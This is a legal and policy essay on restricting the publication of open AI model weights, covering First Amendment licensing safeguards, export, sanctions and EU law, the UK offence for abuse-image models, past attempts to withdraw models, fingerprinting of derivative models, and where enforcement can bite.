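It is unclear whether weights are speech, but Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that lawmakers don't have to wait for an answer. Any system that licenses weights, he argues, should include First Amendment protections either way. This is sensible, because a court could otherwise strike down the whole system years after it began.

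The basic protections come from a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film censorship system because it set no deadline for a court decision and left exhibitors to challenge refusals themselves. A careful drafter would follow this and later cases by including narrow criteria, a short deadline, prompt review by a judge, and a burden of proof on the government. Mark and Scher recommend much the same protections for AI.

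Consider a simple rule: nobody may publish the weights of a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP without a licence from the Commerce Department, which will refuse if publication would harm national security. The compute threshold is precise enough, but the rest of the rule fails every test:

| Safeguard | Problem with the simple rule | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow criteria | "Harm national security" could mean almost anything | Refuse only if the model, without its safeguards, exceeds a published score on named tests for weapons or hacking |
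| Short deadline | The Department can take as long as it likes | If the Department hasn't acted within 30 days, the developer may publish |
| Prompt judicial review | Export-control law exempts licensing from most ordinary court review | A judge decides within 30 days |
| Burden on the government | The developer has to prove that the model is safe | The Department has 10 days after a refusal to go to court, where it must prove its case |

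The repaired rule could delay publication by at most 70 days before the first court ruling. In the summer of 2026, the best open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, so the longest delay would equal between a third and 60% of that gap. A delay of that length would annoy developers but would not make their models obsolete.

Shifting the burden of proof to the government removes much of what makes a licence attractive to regulators. The licence becomes closer to a compulsory waiting period, after which officials need a judge's approval to stop the release. The shift also means an agency can't refuse a licence to publish speech by leaving the application unanswered, though treating silence as refusal is reasonable for a very large training run.

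Licence conditions must also be ones that developers of open models can meet. Nobel and colleagues give the example of California's vetoed SB 1047, whose duties to monitor and control a model after release would have been impossible to fulfil once others had the weights. A licence with such conditions would effectively ban publishing the weights.

A fair procedure is not enough if weights are fully protected speech. Maryland's censors were supposed to look for obscene films, which the First Amendment doesn't protect, and the safeguards were meant to keep them from blocking lawful films by mistake. A model that can help with biological weapons doesn't clearly fit any existing category of unprotected speech, so the government would also have to convince the court that the danger justified the ban, using test results that are often open to dispute.

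The Trump administration's current safety review does badly on the first safeguard. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a de facto licensing system and points out that the government has not published the framework, so it is unclear which models are covered. The review appears to exclude open-weight models, which avoids the constitutional question for now. After the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* called for public criteria that define which capabilities trigger a review and how severe a problem must be. The same criteria would be a good start for a publication licence.

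Officials would also need legal authority to require the licence. Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorise any rule of great economic or political importance, so Mark and Scher think a licensing system needs a new statute. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

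### Exceptions in export and sanctions law

The most obvious existing trade laws for restricting the publication of weights have exceptions for information. US export rules do not apply to technology or software that its owner has "published", meaning made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on a public website is enough. A model that a hub gives only to approved users might not count as published, so restricting downloads could bring the weights back under export control.

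The government applied this exception to weights in its January 2025 export rule. The forum post *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the exception as a serious gap.

The Commerce Department could close the gap fairly easily by amending its regulations, since the exception is part of them and the Department has narrowed it before. Since 2020 it has kept control over printer-ready gun files even when they are on the internet. People who publish source code for nonstandard encryption also have to email the government the code's web address. This small notice requirement could be a model for weights. Extending export control to published weights would still raise the First Amendment question.

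The exception for information in sanctions law is harder to change, because Congress wrote it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most US sanctions, lets the president block trade with foreign companies in an emergency. Since 1988 Congress has barred the president from using this power to regulate "information or informational materials", directly or indirectly. The exception applies to any medium, and the law's examples include publications, films, photographs and compact disks. It doesn't cover certain controlled exports, so it gives stronger protection to an American who downloads a Chinese model than to one who sends sensitive technology abroad.

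No court or Treasury decision is known to have applied this exception to model weights. The closest precedent again involves TikTok. In 2020 two federal judges blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban the app, partly because the ban would have indirectly restricted the videos and other material people exchanged on it. The 2025 ruling concerned a separate law that Congress passed later.

If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot AI and told Hugging Face to remove Kimi K3, the company could argue that a finished file of weights is informational material, like a book on a disk. The government could answer that the file is a working tool that nobody reads. Neither argument is clearly stronger. The Treasury would have a stronger case for stopping Americans from paying Moonshot for hosted inference or custom models, because it has long read the exception for informational material as covering only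 material that already exists.

### The European Union

European law also protects free expression, but it has no equally strong presumption against requiring permission in advance. It can allow prior restraints if the law imposing them is clear and the courts examine them carefully. The EU has nevertheless chosen to regulate developers without making them apply for permission to publish.

The AI Act exempts open models from some duties. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, and its terms must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model doesn't qualify if its terms allow only research or exclude very large companies, or if the developer charges for access.

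A developer that qualifies for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and business customers or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It still has to follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Nobel and colleagues criticise the Act for oversimplifying openness, since a developer can open or close each of a model's many components separately.

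These exemptions usually end at the Act's "systemic risk" threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer of a fully open model trained with half that much compute would normally qualify, while the developers of the largest Chinese open models would have the same duties as developers of closed models. Some of these duties fit open weights badly. The developer has to protect the model against theft, which is pointless after publication, and report serious incidents, most of which it may never hear about.

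A separate exemption covers open-source AI systems, meaning finished applications rather than models. It doesn't cover prohibited or high-risk uses, or systems that must tell people they are dealing with AI. A company that builds a recruitment tool on an open model therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules by releasing the tool as open source.

Under the Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for a user's illegal file as long as it doesn't know about the file, but it must act quickly once it does. The host must give the public an easy way to report illegal content. A report counts as knowledge if a careful host could see from it, without detailed legal analysis, that the file was illegal. If the host removes the file, it must normally give the uploader its reasons. Courts and other national authorities can also order a removal, but nobody can require a host to monitor everything it stores.

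The procedure suits a hub well, but it does not define which models are illegal. A model trained to produce sexual images of children would clearly be illegal. A model that is merely very good at hacking is not illegal under the Digital Services Act, so a notice about it would achieve nothing unless another law banned it. It is uncertain whether a developer's failure to test its model makes the weights illegal to distribute. A hub that has to guess will probably remove too much from small publishers and too little from large ones, so the Commission should name the model and explain the legal basis when it wants a file taken down.

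### Why hardware is easier

Mark and Scher put hardware outside the First Amendment altogether. This is right for most purposes, since a chip doesn't express anything and a licence to run 100,000 of them doesn't depend on what their owner wants to say. But a government can restrict speech by burdening the equipment used to produce it. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell mostly on a few large newspapers. A rule for all clusters above a certain size should be safe from this objection as long as officials don't grant or refuse licences based on the political slant of the models trained there.

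A register also requires companies to disclose information, and the First Amendment sometimes protects people from having to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) warns that disclosure laws for AI companies could conflict with this protection, with California as an early test. Courts are usually lenient when the government asks a business for plain facts, but stricter when it asks for opinions. In 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and disinformation. Questions about a cluster's location, owner and number of chips are therefore fairly safe, while a demand that a developer explain its views on catastrophic risk is easier to challenge.

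The more practical limit on a hardware register is the law on searches. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that let police inspect a hotel's guest records on demand, because the hotel had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. A law that gives officials access to a cloud provider's customer records should give the provider that chance, except in an emergency.

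## Enforcing a restriction after weights have been released

Some models will be found to be dangerous only after release, and some developers will publish without permission. Officials then have to deal with copies that other people already hold. Governments have hardly any experience of this, but companies have tried several times to withdraw a model, and the UK has passed a law that makes it a crime to possess one kind of model.

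### Why nobody can recall a model

A copy of a weights file is identical to the original, costs almost nothing to make and runs without any contact with the developer. Many phone apps connect to their maker's server, so the maker can deny them service. But weights are only data, and the program that reads them usually comes from somebody else, so the developer cannot turn a copy off.

### What happened when companies tried

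On 3 March 2023, someone posted a BitTorrent link on 4chan to the leaked weights of Meta's first LLaMA models. The download included all four sizes of the model, about 220 gigabytes in total, and took an hour and a half on a 310 Mbit/s connection. Meta asked websites to take copies down. Later that month it sent GitHub a copyright notice against llama-dl, a program that fetched the weights, and GitHub removed the program. But a programmer had already released free software for running LLaMA on a laptop, and a copy of the weights that a user uploaded to Hugging Face in April was still there two years later.

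Meta's effort was a fairly weak test of enforcement. It relied on copyright, and no court had decided whether copyright protects weights. Meta also lost most of its reason to continue on 18 July, when it released Llama 2, a better model that nearly anyone could use, including most businesses.

The attempt to withdraw Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, went even worse. The start-up Runway published it on Hugging Face in October 2022. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a collection of image links used to train such models, included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. They recommended that sites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safety measures. Runway deleted its page in late August 2024 without giving a reason. Within about a day, users had put up a replacement on the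 same site, with the same model name under a different account. Programs that had fetched the model from Runway could switch to the replacement by changing one line.

This case provides little evidence about how a legal ban would work. Runway withdrew its own copy, and nobody ordered Hugging Face to remove the others. Such an order would have been easy to carry out, because the replacement was on Hugging Face's own servers.

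Civitai's May 2025 ban on add-ons that imitate real people went further. *Deepfakes on Demand*, by Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford (2025), had counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models of this kind, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the models depicted women. Although payment companies had pushed for the ban, Civitai's card processor stopped serving the site the same month.

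By July, the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the removed add-ons on Hugging Face, where users had organised to repost them. That equals about a seventh of the models in the Oxford count, but the comparison is rough because the count wasn't limited to Civitai, users may have reposted other add-ons where journalists didn't look, and they probably saved the most popular ones first. Still, most of the add-ons seem to have become harder to find, which is more than Meta or Runway achieved.

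None of this destroyed the copies people already had. The Oxford figures work out at about 430 downloads per model. If each download went to a different person, and each of them independently had a 99% chance of deleting the file when asked, the chance that no copy would survive is

$$0.99^{430} \approx 1.3\%$$

### A country that bans possession

Making, possessing or sharing images of child sexual abuse, including AI-generated ones, has long been a crime in the UK, but models adapted to produce them were not illegal. According to a government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders train ordinary image models on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the resulting models to each other. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, discovered a web page linking to models that reproduced the likeness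 of 128 named victims.

There is good reason to target the model as well as the images. Gorwa and Veale point out that a single image may distress the people who see it, but someone could connect a model to an automated system that spreads its output across the internet.

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for creating these images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence covers a weights file, a small add-on and a website that runs the model for users. The maximum sentence is five years.

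An accused person has a defence if they prove that they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what the thing was. Someone who received it without asking also has a defence to possession if they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. A host is not liable for a user's file if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. Managers who consented to a company's offence can be guilty too, and prosecutors can pursue British nationals and companies for what they do abroad.

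Parliament passed the Act on 29 April 2026, but the offence did not take effect immediately. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police forces, explains that only certain provisions began on 29 June and others need further regulations. In late August, the official online text of *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, the section that creates the offence, still marked it as not in force. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) described such models as already illegal in October, but no start date or prosecution is known. Prosecutors have relied on the older offences. In October 2024, a court in Bolton jailed Hugh Nelson for 18 years for crimes that included using AI software to turn ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images, which he sold.

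The older law shows the limits of criminalising possession. The IWF (2026) confirmed more photorealistic AI images of child abuse in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (6,310 against just over 4,500, according to Free Press Journal). These figures count only the images analysts found and assessed, so they can't show how many there would have been if possession were legal. But a serious criminal penalty hasn't stopped people from making them.

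The offence depends on what somebody made or adapted the model for. Stable Diffusion 1.5 therefore stays legal, but a version trained to produce abuse images will be illegal. According to the factsheet, the offence won't criminalise AI developers. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* describes a similar offence for generators of fake intimate images of adults.

This test would not work for a general model that is dangerous because it happens to be good at hacking. Thousands of companies might be using the same model to write software, and a prosecutor could not show that anyone had adapted it for crime. A government could instead publish a list of banned models, but if it made possession a crime, people who had lawfully downloaded a listed model would immediately become offenders. It would be better to prohibit supplying or hosting a listed model, give existing users a deadline for deleting it,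 and reserve prison for people who keep it to do harm.

### When an altered copy is still the same model

Enforcing a list of banned models requires a way to recognise them. The simplest is to compare hashes, short codes that a computer calculates from files. DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) describes new British rules that require pornography sites to check uploads in this way against a database of known abuse material. Hugging Face already calculates a hash for every large file, so it could find exact copies of a banned model with almost no extra work.

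Changing even one of a model's weights completely changes the usual kind of hash. Most changes are innocent, such as compressing the model to fit on a laptop. A hash list would need thousands of entries to cover the converted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, and somebody would have to find each version first.

The law therefore has to define how much change makes a new model. Existing definitions use the compute spent on the change. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on the developer's duties for its changes if it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For a model trained with $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about as much as the largest Chinese models, a third is $6.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which would cost about $12 million on H100s rented at $2.50 an hour and run at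 40% utilisation. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set the threshold for the largest models at $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and $10 million.

These lines seem reasonable for deciding who has to write the documentation, but small changes to a model can matter a great deal. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600, or one twenty-thousandth of $12 million, turning the smallest LLaMA model, which only continued a text, into an assistant that followed instructions.

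A ban should extend to more of a model's derivatives than an approval does. It should cover every descendant, however much further training it has had, until someone shows that a particular descendant passes the tests. Approval should carry over to compressed versions and minor changes, because testers should already have removed the safeguards before measuring what the model could do. It should not carry over to versions with substantial new training in a dangerous subject, even if that training was cheap, because nobody has tested the abilities the training may have added.

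### Testing whether one model descends from another

Model fingerprinting is a way to check whether one model was derived from another, using signs that remain after the file is changed. It works because developers normally start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights even if they use the same text. A derivative starts with its parent's weights and usually stays fairly close to them.

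Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford turned this into a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). Inside a model, thousands of small units do their work side by side, and random starting weights give no reason for any particular unit to come first. The test measures how similar two models are, unit by unit. It then shuffles the units of one model and measures again, many times. If the models are unrelated, the original order should match no better than the shuffled ones. With $N$ shuffles, of which $k$ match at least as well as the original order, the probability of getting such a good match by chance is

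$$p = \frac{1 + k}{N + 1}$$

If none of 999 shuffles does as well, $p$ is 0.001. Zhu and colleagues tried their tests on all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and identified every related pair. However, the models all had the same basic design, and hubs host models with many other designs.

Another method detects derivatives without access to the weights. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena (2025) give a suspect model and its supposed parent the same prompts and count how often both continue with the same word. If the suspect agrees with the parent significantly more often than unrelated models do, it is probably a descendant. They tested over 600 models with up to 4 billion weights each. They found 80–90% of the derivatives, and 90–95% of the models they identified as derivatives were correctly identified.

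With similar error rates, most of the models flagged on a hub would be false alarms, because nearly every model there is unrelated to the banned one. Suppose a test wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models and finds 85% of derivatives, and that a banned model has 500 derivatives among the 2.96 million models on Hugging Face. The test would flag 425 derivatives and about 29,600 unrelated models, so only 1.4% of its flags would be correct. If the hub tested only the 44,000 pages that account for almost all downloads, and all 500 derivatives were among them, there would be about 435 false alarms and roughly half of the flags would be correct. Staff could check the 860 or so flagged models by hand. A hub should also use the weight-based test where it can, because it has the files, and using more shuffles can reduce the risk of a false match.

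A dispute in July 2025 shows why a court should not accept a similarity score by itself. An anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei's Pangu Pro model derived from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, because a statistic based on the two models' weights had a correlation of 0.927. Huawei denied the claim, and critics replied that the same method gave high scores for other models with no known connection. A regulator would need to publish how often its test wrongly matches unrelated models of similar design, and let the accused developer respond with training records.

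Fingerprinting also doesn't settle how the law should treat distillation, in which a model is trained on another model's answers. The new model starts from its own random weights, so it isn't a descendant in this sense, although it may have learned many of the same abilities. Officials would have to test what it can do, as they would with any new model.

### Stopping the model where people use it

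Officials don't have to find every copy if they can stop most people from using one.

| Point of control | What an order could do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted inference | End paid access to the model | Services in other countries |
| Cloud companies | Remove the model from their catalogues | Customers who load their own copy |
| App stores | Remove apps that depend on the model | The same service on a website |
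| Corporate buyers | End its use in firms that audit their software | Individuals and careless firms |

Hosted inference is the most promising place to enforce a restriction, since anyone who serves a model like Kimi K3 to the public needs racks of AI chips and a way to take payment. Officials could also check compliance without asking to see the provider's servers. They could buy access as ordinary customers, send a few thousand prompts and compare the answers with those of the banned model, as Nikolić and colleagues did.

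Cloud companies could remove a model from their catalogues in an afternoon. They know much less about a customer who rents chips and loads a private copy, because chip-hours don't show which model is running. A contract term against banned models would help mainly after an investigation had found one in use.

App stores act quickly once somebody complains, but they don't seem to search very hard for violations themselves. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, reported finding 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress people in photographs. Both companies' rules already prohibited this kind of sexual content. Apple removed 28 apps after the group contacted it.

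Large companies may need little more than a warning to comply with a restriction. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) tells corporate buyers that hosted providers may offer contractual protections, support and established security controls. Buyers who want these won't get them from an illegal copy. Open Source For You, a trade site, reports that the State Department warned American companies about the risks of Chinese models on 8 July 2026, and that congressional committees have investigated Airbnb and the coding company Cursor over their use of Chinese AI. None of this made the models illegal, and warnings alone haven't deterred most customers, since Chinese models still accounted for 45–46% of the business use that the site attributes to OpenRouter.

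A government could go further by refusing to buy from companies that use a banned model. The United States has done this with Huawei's telecommunications equipment since 2020. Such a rule works on companies that want government contracts, even without inspections, because falsely denying that they use the model could cost them far more than switching to another.

### Hosts and users in other countries

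An order to a hub can affect users far beyond the country that issues it. If an American court made Hugging Face delete a model, users in Paris and Nairobi would lose that source too. The same order would not affect ModelScope in China.

A country without a large hub can usually only block access for its own residents. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the company's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. The weights of DeepSeek's models stayed on Hugging Face, where Italians could still download them. In July 2025, Civitai blocked visitors from the UK to avoid the cost of complying with the country's Online Safety Act. Most British users lost access to the site, but the models remained available to everybody else.

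Some American proposals would treat models as imports. Just Security describes a bill by Senator Josh Hawley that would ban importing AI models, including open ones, from China and exporting them there. Customs officers can't inspect a download, so in practice the ban would fall on American hubs, cloud companies and business users. The bill has not passed.

MacCarthy argues that the real enforcement problem is hosts and users outside American jurisdiction, and he wants the United States to cooperate with China. The two countries already work together against child abuse networks and online scam centres. He also argues that the United States would have more leverage if foreign developers had to follow its safety rules to sell there.

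Restrictions are probably easiest to enforce against child abuse material, because no government wants to protect the people who make it and no respectable company depends on it. Governments are less likely to agree about a powerful general model. China might help to remove a model that makes pathogens easier to produce, since an epidemic would threaten China too, but it is unlikely to delete a leading Chinese company's model just because American officials consider that model too good at hacking.

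### Does a ban stop only the law-abiding?

The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that a ban would be futile because "once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes." Legitimate American companies and researchers would lose access, while criminals abroad would download the model anyway. According to Open Source For You, American officials concede that they can't realistically remove or block models that companies have already downloaded and run themselves.

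MacCarthy replies that people say the same about guns, yet many countries have banned them and become safer. But guns are easier to control than model weights, because police can seize a gun and its owner can't email a perfect copy to a friend. Copyright is a better comparison, since films and music are also files. The piracy evidence is mixed. Brett Danaher and colleagues studied court orders that made British internet providers block piracy sites. When the providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users mostly went to other piracy sites and did not use legal services more. When they blocked 53 sites in 2014, affected users pirated less and used legal subscription services 7–12% more, even though anyone determined to find the films still could.

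The model cases fit this pattern. Runway removed one page, which changed almost nothing. Civitai's ban removed the main source of add-ons and seems to have made most of them harder to get.

Services that run models for the public are even easier to reduce. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that made fake nude pictures and had received 200 million visits in six months. By June 2025, ten of the sites were offline or inaccessible in California. New ones have surely opened since, but their operators had to find customers and payment companies again.

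LLaMA is the best evidence for Peng's side, because curious people got the weights while businesses avoided them. Meta's terms prohibited commercial use, so in April 2023 a group of companies and researchers announced RedPajama, a project to reproduce LLaMA's training data and build models that businesses could use lawfully. But businesses' response to LLaMA also shows that a ban could steer them towards models that have passed safety tests.

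How much a ban helps depends on the kind of harm. Fake nudes and fraud grow with the number of users, many of whom are casual and will give up if the tool takes an evening to find. A mass-casualty attack needs only one capable and determined person. Suppose 10,000 people would get a model if it were legal, and one in 10,000 would attempt such an attack with it. The expected number of attempts is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. If a ban kept away 90% of users but only half of the would-be attackers, the chance would still be 39%. That is a large reduction by the standards of most safety measures, but not nearly enough to make releasing the model safe.

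A ban mainly burdens the people who obey it. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to analyse the attack of July 2026, and banning that model would have taken it from the defenders but not necessarily from the next attacker. Any ban on a general model should therefore let hospitals, security companies and researchers apply to keep using it. These users are easy to identify, so an authority can exempt them even if it can't find every illegal copy.
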